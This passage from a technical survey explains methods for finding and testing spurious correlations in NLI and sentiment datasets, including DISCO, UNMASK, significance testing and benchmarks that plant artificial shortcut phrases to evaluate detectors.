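Data from different people might help more than extra data from the same people. If one worker tends to use "amazing" in positive reviews and another in negative ones, the two habits partly cancel. But adding workers would not remove habits that everyone shares. Gardner and colleagues point out that some habits are shared because they reflect ordinary usage or because all the workers read the same instructions.

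### Weak links in common words

For their main test, Gardner and colleagues calculated a z-statistic for each of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI. The dataset has three equally common labels, so they set p₀ to 1/3. They used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a z of about 5. A word that occurs 10,000 times reaches this if 35.7% of its occurrences have the same label.

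A very large number of words passed, including many that a PMI ranking would have missed. "For" and "to" scored highest for the neutral label, and "there" scored highest for entailment. These words are only mildly associated with their labels, but they are so frequent that chance can't plausibly explain the association. The high scores for "for" and "to" fit the earlier finding that crowd workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick".

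It is less clear whether such weak links affect a model. Gardner and colleagues tested this by training ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence. The average probability the model assigned to the label was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

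The model had evidently learned some of these associations, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a single word with no context is a very unnatural input. Strong cues such as "nobody" also have high z-statistics, so the averages don't show how much of the effect comes from weak cues.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) treats weak links in common phrases as noise and uses a score that ranks them lower. The score starts from local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies the logarithm in PMI by the number of times the pattern and the label occur together. LMI corrects PMI's bias toward rare patterns but favors common ones too strongly. Among two-word phrases in SNLI, "in the" had the highest LMI for contradiction. It occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions. "Nobody is" ranked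 only sixth, although all 1,784 of its occurrences are in contradictions.

Román Jaimes's log-frequency version, LF-LMI, replaces the count with its logarithm:

LF-LMI = log count(pattern, label) × log [ p(label | pattern) / p(label) ]

This moved "nobody is" to the top, with a score of 8.26. By the same formula, "in the" would score about 2.2. Each of the 15 highest-scoring phrases for contradiction had that label at least 83% of the time. Five of them contained a negation, whereas one of the top 15 by ordinary LMI did.

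This list is easier to interpret, but the phrases it leaves out are also statistically significant. For example, "in the" has a z-statistic over 30, compared with about 26 for "nobody has", which is in LF-LMI's top 15. LF-LMI is better for finding a few strong cues to remove, but finding every way in which a dataset departs from balance requires a significance test.

LF-LMI also has no threshold for ruling out chance. In the running example, using natural logarithms, "this book" scores 2.7, the rare phrase 1.1 and the common word 0.8, the same order as NPMI gives. The rare phrase still ranks above the common word, even though only the rare phrase's link to the label could easily be a coincidence. In a dataset as large as SNLI, this hardly affects the top of the list, because even a phrase that always had the label contradiction would need about 350 occurrences to reach the top 15.

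### Combining strength and significance

The filter in UNMASK requires a link to be both statistically significant and reasonably strong. It tests significance with Fisher's exact test, which uses the same four counts as an odds ratio (texts with and without the pattern, split by whether they have the label). The p-value is the probability of seeing counts at least this lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Because the test calculates this probability exactly, it remains valid for small counts, where the z-statistic can overstate the evidence. For the five-review phrase, a z of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 1.3%, but the true probability is 1/32, or 3.1%.

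Ravuru and Srivastava apply the filter to their sample of 5,000 MultiNLI pairs as follows:

1. Split the pairs at random into a discovery part (70%) and a held-out part (30%), with the same mix of labels in each.
2. In the discovery part, run Fisher's test on every combination of a pattern and a label. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 combinations. Keep those that remain significant after a correction for multiple testing, have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and rest on at least five pairs that contain the pattern.
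3. Repeat the test on the held-out part, and drop any combination that is no longer significant or whose odds ratio falls below 1.5.
4. Drop a pattern if it occurs in more than 90% of the pairs with its label in both parts (the coverage ceiling).
5. Drop a rule if its confidence is below 35% in both parts (the precision floor).

In step 2, Ravuru and Srivastava correct for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the links that pass. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 0.05/516. That link and all those before it pass. The largest p-value to pass was 0.00399. A Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the risk of even one false discovery, and over 516 tests it would have required a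 p-value of about 0.0001. Some false discoveries may get through Benjamini–Hochberg, but it keeps more of the real links, and the held-out data provide a second check.

The second check, on held-out data, is useful because a pattern can do well in the discovery part by luck, which is unlikely to repeat in new data. As with test accuracy, though, a random split doesn't protect against a bias in how the dataset was made, so "this book" → positive would pass both checks.

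Of the three patterns in the running example, only "this book" is likely to pass the whole filter. The common word has a z-statistic of 7.1, but its odds ratio of 1.49 is just below the minimum of 1.5. The rare phrase would probably occur only three or four times in the discovery part, below the minimum of five.

The coverage ceiling removes patterns that appear in almost every text with a given label, because Ravuru and Srivastava reason that such patterns may simply define the label. But the ceiling could also remove a real shortcut that affected nearly all the texts with one label. One of their ten final patterns, which tests whether a premise and a hypothesis share more than two words, was true of 88.5% of the entailed pairs in the held-out part, just below the 90% limit, and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on it. The precision floor is much less demanding, since a confidence of 35% is barely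 above the 33% expected by chance with three equally common labels.

To choose the final ten patterns, the program averages the logarithm of the odds ratio (rescaled from 0 to 1), the confidence, and the share of texts with the label that contain the pattern. It then groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the best from each group. A rare pattern can still rank at the top if its odds ratio is high. The top-ranked rule for MultiNLI was the "always" and "never" rule that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on. Its reported confidence (0.83) and coverage (1% of about 500 contradictions) imply that only about six held-out pairs contained the pattern, five of them contradictions.

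Ravuru and Srivastava ran the filter on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. In one of its six subsets, which covers precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. In another, naming a Harry Potter house was significantly associated with the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attributed this to noise tied to one topic. A significance test can show that a link exists in a particular dataset, but not that it reflects a general habit of the people who made the dataset.

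### Labels or predictions

All the scores so far compare patterns with the labels in the dataset. DISCO instead compares patterns with the trained model's predictions on the training texts. In its NPMI, p(label | pattern) is the fraction of pattern-containing texts for which the model predicts the label, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Calculating PMI from the model's predicted labels can show that the model links a pattern to a label more strongly than its data does. Suppose the model labels 392 of the 400 "this book" reviews as positive, although only 320 of them are, and labels half of all reviews positive. The PMI then rises from 0.68 to 0.97 bits. Using predicted labels also makes the list of candidates specific to one model, so the scores have to be recalculated whenever the model changes. Zhang and colleagues don't give the cut-off they used.

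The two ways of scoring differ only where the model's predictions differ from the labels, and a well-trained model classifies most of its training texts correctly. A model that classified every review correctly while ignoring the phrase "this book" would still label 320 of those 400 reviews positive, and the phrase would still have a PMI of 0.68. A pattern can therefore score high against the predictions even if the model doesn't rely on it at all.

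## Testing whether the trained model relies on a pattern

A model may ignore a correlated pattern because other words in the same texts are already enough to predict the label. Training changes a model mainly where its predictions are wrong. Suppose the positive reviews containing "this book" also contain words like "excellent" and "loved", and the model labels these reviews positive with 99% confidence because of those words. Giving weight to "this book" would then barely improve the predictions, so the model may never learn to use it.

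Models also learn some features more easily than others. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a language model's decisions is predicted by how easily the feature can be extracted from the model after pre-training and how much evidence for it the later training data contain. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that in image experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, some models relied on a feature with a simple, linear relation to the label even though another feature, with a more complicated relation, predicted the label better.

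The same mismatch appears when one compares whole datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar and colleagues replaced the premise of an NLI pair with a premise from a random other pair, which nearly always makes "neutral" the correct label. They then counted how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changed. For models trained on MultiNLI, it changed only 47–82% of the time. For models trained on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about passages, an equivalent swap changed the answer at least 97% of the time. Yet classifiers trained on part of the input scored up to 98.5% on SQuAD2.0 and only 61.7% on MultiNLI. The dataset with the stronger partial-input cues produced the models that depended on them less. (The swap has a blind spot. Two random texts share few words, so a model that merely checked for shared words would pass.)

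A model's reliance on a pattern can also vary from text to text. Srikanth and Rudinger edited the premises of SNLI pairs in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, and RoBERTa classified about 73% of the edited pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 90% on pairs changed from contradiction to entailment, but 42% on pairs changed from neutral to entailment. A simpler model based on word counts scored 16% overall.

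Those experiments change half of the input at once. Testing a single pattern requires adding it to texts or removing it from them while changing as little else as possible. DISCO adds the pattern to new texts, and UNMASK removes it from texts that already have it.

### Inserting the pattern

DISCO's test is meant to handle confounding, where two things correlate because a third influences both. Someone who loved a novel may write both "this book" and "I couldn't put it down" on the fan site. A model might predict "positive" only because of the second phrase, but its predictions would correlate with the first too. Zhang and colleagues treat the meaning of the text as the confounder, since it influences both the pattern and the words around it.

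The remedy is to set the pattern by hand, whatever the rest of the text says. Researchers in causal inference write this as do(s), where s is the pattern. The do-operator distinguishes putting s into a text from coming across a text that happens to contain it:

P(ŷ | s) = Σ P(ŷ | s, c) × P(c | s)

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ P(ŷ | s, c) × P(c)

Here ŷ is the predicted label, c is the context (the rest of the text), and the sums run over all contexts. The first line weights each context by how often it accompanies the pattern, and the second by how common it is in general.

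Suppose a model ignores "this book" and answers "positive" for 95% of positive contexts and 5% of negative ones. Of the reviews with the phrase, 80% are positive, so the first line gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Half of all reviews are positive, so the second line gives 0.5. The correlation disappears when the phrase is equally likely to appear in positive and negative reviews.

It is hard to sample contexts in general, so Zhang and colleagues use a narrower set:

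1. Run the model on contexts from the training set and collect those it scores near 50–50. Formally, |2p − 1| must be less than a small tolerance, where p is the predicted probability of one of the two labels. With a tolerance of 0.1, p has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Put the pattern into each of these contexts.
3. Average the model's predictions for the rule's label over the new texts, and keep the rule if the average exceeds 0.7.

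The table applies this to two invented models, which for simplicity give the same scores to the contexts alone. The first two contexts are Zhang and colleagues' examples.

| Context | Probability of "positive", context alone | With "this book", model A | With "this book", model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| … is on the table | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| … was played in the cinema | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| … came out in March | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
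| … has twelve chapters | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The rule "this book" → positive fails for model A and passes for model B.

A small influence changes the prediction most in contexts that the model scores near 50–50. Moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the odds of "positive" by 2.3. The same change in odds would move a review scored at 5% positive to 11%, which is still clearly negative. A rule that passes the test may therefore decide only doubtful cases. A phrase that raised the average to 0.65 would fail, although it could change the predicted label of many borderline reviews.

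A more serious weakness is the poor quality of the altered texts. Many of the published examples are ungrammatical. One rule for film reviews, found in SBERT (a variant of BERT), was "'t seem to" → negative, where the apostrophe comes from splitting words like "didn't". A counterfactual for this rule reads "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". In a counterfactual for a CLIMATE-FEVER rule, the document is just "climate change" and a full stop. The film review example also shows that a context near 50–50 for the model need not be neutral to a reader, since everything around the inserted phrase is praise.

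A model has seen few texts like these in training, and garbled text may push it toward one label whatever words are inserted. In MultiRC, for instance, the model decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true, and "false" would be a natural response to nonsense. All three MultiRC rules that Zhang and colleagues illustrate predict "false". Inserting random phrases of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the garbling, but they report no such control. They do acknowledge that reusing neutral contexts limits the sample and may make it unlike the training data.

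The share of rules that pass also varies widely by dataset. Nearly every candidate passed on MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, but only a quarter passed on SST-2. The models for the first two datasets may have relied on almost every correlated pair of phrases, but their pass rates may also be high because each insertion disturbs two texts instead of one.

To see whether the final rules reflect what the model does, Zhang and colleagues compared them with two methods that explain individual predictions. LIME hides random words in a text and uses the resulting predictions to estimate how much each word contributed. ExPred is a model trained to pick out the words that justify a label and then predict the label. For each text that satisfies a rule, an agreement score with a maximum of 1 measures how highly the explanation ranks the rule's words. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on the 15 rules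 that cover the most texts, once with the correlation filter alone and once with the causal check added.

| Dataset | LIME, filter only | LIME, with check | ExPred, filter only | ExPred, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| SST-2 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

Agreement is fairly high throughout, but the causal check hardly changes it. The largest gain is 0.045, and on Movies the agreement with LIME fell slightly. On MultiRC the check removed only three candidates, so the two lists of 15 must be nearly the same, and a large change was almost impossible. These scores therefore give little support to the claim that the check separates patterns the model uses from patterns that only correlate with its predictions. The scores are also an imperfect measure, and Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers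 have questioned the quality of LIME's explanations.

### Removing the pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava begin with a screen that needs no altered texts. They take texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label it predicts, and measure how often the model predicts that label anyway. They compare this rate with the rate in texts without the pattern. In the running example, 80 negative reviews contain "this book". If the model labels 24 of them positive (30%), compared with 5% of the other negative reviews, chance can't plausibly explain the difference (z is about 9.8).

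The screen can still mislead, because the 80 reviews may share some other property that causes the model's errors. It also excluded nothing on MultiNLI, where all ten patterns passed on both BERT and RoBERTa.

The main test edits the pattern out:

1. Take a text that contains the pattern and ask GPT-4o for a minimal edit that removes it while leaving the correct label unchanged. The instructions forbid swapping the pattern's words for synonyms.
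2. Run the pattern's code on the edited text to confirm that it now returns "false".
3. Ask Qwen3-32B to label the edited text without telling it the intended answer. If the labels don't match, return the edit to GPT-4o with feedback, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and record the change in the probability of the pattern's label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

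(The formula as printed has the edited text in both terms, which would always give zero. The intended order is clear because Ravuru and Srivastava count a negative value as evidence of reliance.)

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for a review with "this book" and 0.68 after the edit, Δp is −0.12, or −12 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava call a pattern exploited if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant at the 0.01 level. They use a paired t-test, which divides the average change by its standard error. The test compares each text with its own edited version, so differences between texts in topic or difficulty largely cancel.

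The table lists the MultiNLI results in order of the size of the effect. Each effect is an average over three training runs. The effects appear to be for BERT, because Ravuru and Srivastava report effects below 3 points for RoBERTa on three of these patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Texts tested | Effect (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
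| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
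| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
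| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |

The verdicts were the same in all three training runs. The nine patterns confirmed on BERT represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three measure word overlap in different ways, one concerns length, and the rest are mostly variations on negation. When a text contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all together, so the effect of an edit can come from several patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava describe each figure as an upper bound on what the pattern contributes by itself. For their toxicity classifier, they also ran a stricter version of the test that removes only one pattern.

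The individual changes vary widely around the averages. For negation words, an average change of −7.9 points with a t-statistic of −5.75 over 421 texts implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. Removing the negation must have made a large difference to some predictions and little to others.

The edits read much better than DISCO's insertions, but they can change the correct label. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, the probability of "contradiction" should fall, and the test would wrongly count that drop as reliance on a shortcut. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from the toxicity data. The original label still held in 94 of them, and the pattern was gone in 98.

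The overall figure understates the importance of the five failures among the 50 MultiNLI edits. If one edit in ten changes the label and each of those lowers the probability by 50 points, the average falls by 5 points even if the model uses no shortcut. That would account for most of the smaller effects in the table, but hardly for a drop of 15 points. This estimate is pessimistic because the reviewer counted borderline edits, such as softening "never" to "rarely", as failures. The audit also checked only five edits per pattern, which is too few to show whether some patterns fared worse than others.

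### The pattern with the highest odds ratio

The evidence that neither model uses the "always" and "never" pattern is weak. The pattern's effect on BERT (−7.4 points) is larger than the effects of two patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed. The pattern failed their test only because its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.113 for BERT and 0.140 for RoBERTa).

The rejected pattern occurs in about 1% of contradictions, and the test had only 27 distinct texts for it, compared with 421 for negation words. Dividing the average change by its standard deviation, which removes the influence of sample size, gives an effect on BERT of 0.32 for the rejected pattern and 0.28 for negation words. If the t-statistic and the average effect describe similar runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rejected pattern is roughly −17 to +2 points, which includes zero but also effects larger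 than any in the table.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test was underpowered. They put its power at 0.34, meaning it would detect a real effect of the observed size about a third of the time. That figure corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. At the stricter level of 0.01 that they set for the verdict, the power is only about 15%. They regard the result as consistent with the model not using the pattern, but it is equally consistent with the model using it.

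An effect of the same size would reach the threshold with about 70 texts, and about 120 would give an 80% chance of detecting it. More texts would be easy to get. The 27 texts came from a sample of 5,000 pairs, and MultiNLI's full training set of about 393,000 pairs should include over a thousand contradictions with this pattern. Generating and checking the edits for all ten patterns cost about $7 in fees.

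Even with a larger sample, a significant drop could come entirely from the negation words. Every pair that matches this pattern also matches the general negation pattern, because "never", "none" and "no" are on both lists. BERT and RoBERTa both rely on negation words, and the edits usually aim to remove both patterns at once. Testing whether "always" in the premise has any additional effect would require changing that word while leaving the negation intact.

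Ravuru and Srivastava's example of an edit for this pattern also shows how the test could understate a real effect. The original hypothesis says that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited one says that they "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The edited hypothesis still contains negation, so a model that responds to negation in general might not change its prediction.

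RoBERTa's result for one pattern is better evidence that models can ignore a strong correlation. The pattern combines "no" or "none" with "there", "was", "is" or "are", and its odds ratio is 5.4. In a test on 78 texts, the average change was almost exactly zero (t = −0.11). RoBERTa's results are less clear for the other two patterns that only BERT was found to use. The t-statistics were −1.67 and −1.38, so a modest effect remains possible.

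### Sufficiency and necessity

A pattern can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Insertion tests whether the pattern is sufficient to produce the prediction when the rest of the text doesn't favor any label. Removal tests whether the pattern was necessary for the prediction in the texts where it occurred.

Suppose model B from the earlier example classifies a glowing review that contains "this book". Removing the phrase might lower the probability of "positive" only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the rest of the review is enough. The removal test could then show almost no effect, even though adding the phrase to neutral contexts brings the probability to 0.78. The opposite can happen with "not" in "not bad at all". Deleting it may reverse the prediction, but inserting "not" into neutral contexts would do little to make the model predict "positive".

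Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure how necessary and how sufficient each word of a text is for the classifier's prediction. They argue that a good hate-speech classifier should treat "women" in "I hate women" as fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is not hateful. Their method uses a language model to replace random sets of words. Necessity is roughly how often the prediction changes when the word is among those replaced, and sufficiency is roughly how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and others are replaced.

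Filling gaps with a language model produces more fluent texts than DISCO's insertions, but it can reintroduce the confounder. A model trained on hateful posts may fill a gap near "women" with abuse, and the classifier would then respond to the abuse. Balkır and colleagues avoid this by training the gap-filling model only on texts labelled neutral. The same approach could give DISCO readable contexts.

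Even with fluent texts, the result of a sufficiency test depends on the contexts chosen. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, used non-entailed pairs with high word overlap to test whether overlap is enough to make a model predict entailment. RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, correctly classified 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut. The HANS pairs also require the model to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so its errors on HANS may come from the unfamiliar grammar as well as from the overlap.

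### Single words as a cheap test

The one-word inputs that Gardner and colleagues used to show that weak correlations affect a model can also serve as a quick test of reliance. For an NLI model, it works like this:

1. Enter the word as the premise and leave the hypothesis empty.
2. Enter it as the hypothesis and leave the premise empty.
3. Average the two probabilities that the model gives to the label of interest.

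No one has to write or check any edits. Testing all 28,000 words in SNLI would take 56,000 very short inputs, which is a small job for a model of this size.

Like DISCO's insertions, testing the model on one-word inputs tests sufficiency, but with an empty context instead of a neutral one. It has a similar weakness because the inputs are unnatural. Gardner and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing words with high and low z-statistics, since any general reaction to one-word inputs affects both groups and mostly cancels out. For RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the gap between the groups was 2.2 points for entailment, much smaller than for SNLI, probably because a model can learn less about individual words from so few examples.

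The score is rougher for a single word because averaging over the two positions dilutes a cue that works in only one. If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 when "nobody" is the hypothesis and 0.3 when it is the premise, the word scores 0.6. The test is most useful for choosing which words to check with the more demanding edits. It can't detect reliance on word overlap, which had the largest effects on MultiNLI, because a single word has nothing to overlap with.

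## Building a benchmark with planted shortcuts

A person could check which of the 154 rules DISCO found in the Movies reviews rest on spurious features, but not how many shortcuts DISCO missed, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real dataset. To count misses, researchers plant shortcuts, which some papers call decoys. They alter the training data so that a chosen pattern correlates with a label, train a model on the altered data, and check whether the detection method reports the pattern.

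Planting doesn't help with counting false alarms. The dataset's original shortcuts are still there, so a reported rule that nobody planted may be correct.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that researchers had given too little thought to what they planted, and proposed two requirements, which often conflict. A planted shortcut should be adoptable, meaning that the model can learn it and gains enough by doing so. A model that ignores word order, for example, cannot learn a rule about where a word appears. The shortcut should also be natural, meaning that it could occur in real data and a reader would not spot it at once.

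### What to plant

The simplest choice is an invented word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words to test salience methods, which score how much each word in a text contributes to a prediction. The same data would serve to test a rule miner. Two of the authors, Filippova and Ebert (2022), explain the idea in a blog post of the same title, using the words "zeroa" and "onea". There are three types of shortcut:

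- Single token: "zeroa" anywhere in a text means class 0, and "onea" means class 1.
- Token in context: the same words determine the label, but only if a third invented word is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both words must be present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

With the ordered pair, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0 (negative), while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original positive label. The two-word types imitate cues like "3 out of 10", in which "3" means nothing by itself.

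The type of shortcut determines which methods could detect it. The invented words can be up to 50 tokens apart, so a miner that considers only consecutive words, as DISCO's did, could express neither of the two-word types. Hedderich and colleagues' word sets ignore order, so they could express a token in context but not an ordered pair.

Zhang and colleagues planted short phrases, most of them four words long, in pairs with one phrase for each label. Some of them are:

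| Dataset | First phrase | Second phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Movies, SST-2 | "the following comment is" → negative | "this review is crawled" → positive |
| Movies, SST-2 | "contents gmina cornered hapoel" → negative | "tornadoes huricane earthquakes deserts" → positive |
| MultiRC | "ten nine eight seven" → false | "one two three four" → true |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | "ten nine eight seven" → irrelevant | "one two three four" → relevant |

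The planted phrase goes at the start of the text, or at the start of both texts in MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER. It is a run of consecutive words, which is the kind of pattern DISCO's miner looks for. The benchmark therefore tests the later stages of the method, but it can't show how often real shortcuts fall outside the pattern language.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts, including several kinds that no fixed phrase can express. They started with the word "honestly" and then replaced it with a random choice from 15 similar phrases, such as "frankly speaking". Next, they began each review with "I wrote this review in" followed by a country or a city, and made countries more common in reviews with high ratings. Two more kinds concern style (formal or casual, Shakespeare or Hemingway). The last two concern topic. One of them pairs, for instance,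 a review of how a beer feels in the mouth with an unrelated review of its smell that has a matching rating.

The country shortcut would be very hard to find by counting phrases. The Yelp training set has 9,500 reviews, and at full strength about half of them name one of 150 countries, so each country appears in about 32 reviews. Of those, 40% have the top rating, compared with 20% of all reviews. This gives a z of about 2.8, well below the 4.9 needed when testing 20,000 candidates. BERT learned the shortcut anyway, and applied it to countries and cities absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 65.0% when the test set had the same correlation as the training set, and 38.1% when Zhou and colleagues reversed the correlation.

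Zhou and colleagues planted styles by having a language model, Llama2-70b, rewrite the reviews. This risks changing the label along with the style. GPT-4 compared the formal Yelp reviews with the originals and rated them 4.1 out of 5 on average for preserving the reviewer's attitude, where 4 means "75% similar". If formal rewriting tends to soften complaints, formality becomes a weak but genuine sign of a milder review. Zhou and colleagues accept that the labels of middling reviews may have shifted, but expect no effect on their conclusions. A planted style also makes scoring harder, because someone has to decide whether a rule like "thine" → positive counts as detecting the Shakespearean style.

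### How much to plant

Two numbers describe the strength of a planted shortcut:

contamination rate = texts that contain the shortcut / all training texts

label bias = texts that contain the shortcut and have its most common label / texts that contain the shortcut

Suppose someone adds a phrase to 2,000 of 10,000 reviews, and 1,800 of those 2,000 are positive. The contamination rate is 20% and the label bias is 90%. Idahl and colleagues had already defined the same two quantities as coverage and productivity, adapting them from earlier work on cues in an argument-comprehension dataset. Both apply equally well to natural shortcuts, such as "this book" in the running example, which has a coverage of 4% and a productivity of 80%.

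The bias formula printed in the DISCO paper leaves out the division, so in this example it would give 1,800. Zhang and colleagues clearly mean a share, since they set the bias to 60% or 90%. They combined each bias value with contamination rates of 20% and 80%, which makes four settings.

A single phrase can't produce every combination of contamination and bias. At 80% contamination and 90% bias, 7,200 of the 10,000 reviews would have to contain the phrase and be positive, but only 5,000 reviews are positive. Unless Zhang and colleagues also changed labels, the 80% must be the total for several phrases associated with different labels.

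Even 20% is far above the frequency of most natural shortcuts. For example, "nobody is" → contradiction, one of the strongest cues in SNLI, occurs in about 0.3% of the pairs. Success at these settings therefore does not reliably predict how a method would handle rarer cues.

Zhou and colleagues control strength with one number, λ, between 0 and 1. They insert "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rises with the rating: 0 for one star, then 0.25λ, 0.5λ, 0.75λ and λ for five stars. Since the five ratings are equally common, the contamination rate is λ/2. The label bias is

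λ / (0.25λ + 0.5λ + 0.75λ + λ) = 0.4

whatever the value of λ. Lowering λ makes the word rarer without making it a weaker sign of a high rating when it does appear. What it does weaken is the evidence from the word's absence. At λ = 1 every five-star review contains "honestly", so a review without it cannot have five stars, whereas at λ = 0.6 it still can.

### Inserting words or deleting texts

To make each altered text, Bastings and colleagues copied a random training text, inserted the invented words at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut. These copies made each dataset 20% larger, so one text in six contained the shortcut.

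In a balanced dataset, about half of these copies have a label that contradicts the rest of the text, like the negative label on "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". A model can't predict such labels from sentiment, so training strongly favors learning the shortcut. For the two-word types, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single invented words into some unaltered texts and kept their labels. Otherwise, the model might have learned to treat any text with a strange word differently.

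Another method keeps the labels unchanged and adds "zeroa" mostly to texts that are already negative. This is closer to how natural shortcuts arise, but the model may not learn to use the word because the rest of the text already predicts the label.

Inserted words are often easy to spot without a detector, just by reading a few sentences. In an earlier benchmark that Idahl and colleagues criticise, researchers inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, producing sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level".

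Idahl and colleagues instead planted a shortcut by only deleting examples. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, and trained BERT on the rest. The remaining sentences were unaltered and correctly labeled, but "movie" now appeared only in positive ones. On test sentences containing "movie", the model's accuracy was 47.5%, about what it would get by calling all of them positive. The shortcut affected less than 3.3% of the texts. They don't report how a model trained on the full dataset does on the same sentences, but BERT normally gets about 93% on SST-2.

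Deleting texts is a deliberate version of the biased collection that Gardner and colleagues modelled, so the same formula gives the fraction to delete. For a word equally common in both classes, a label bias of 60% requires deleting a third of the counterexamples, and 90% requires deleting eight ninths. The method cannot make a word much more common than it already is, so it cannot reach a contamination rate of 20% for most words.

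It also leaves some doubt about what the shortcut is. Removing the negative sentences with "movie" also removes those with "this movie" and "the movie", so these phrases become just as predictive. A detector that reports "this movie" → positive has arguably found the planted shortcut, but the model might be using either pattern. An invented word such as "gmina" avoids this problem because it isn't part of common phrases, and it is clearly not a reason to dislike a film. However, it also makes the test easier. At 20% contamination, a person reading ten training texts would see about two with a nonsense phrase. They would need to read about 30 to come across one affected by the "movie" shortcut, and would notice nothing odd about it.

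### Verifying that the model learned the shortcut

A detector may fail to report a planted phrase because it overlooked something the model uses, or because the model never learned the phrase. Suppose someone plants ten phrases and a detector reports six of them. The detector missed four if the model learned all ten, but none if the model learned only those six. The score can also be too high, because a program that merely counts phrases will get credit for reporting a planted phrase that the model ignores.

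Bastings and colleagues therefore ran two checks before testing any salience method. Both use a fully synthetic test set, in which every text contains the shortcut and the label follows from it:

1. The model trained on the altered data should get close to 100% of these texts right.
2. A model of the same design trained on the original data should do no better than chance.

The first check shows that the model applies the shortcut to new texts, and the second shows that nothing else in the texts reveals the label. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, the lowest accuracy on the first check was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The models trained on the original data all scored 50%.

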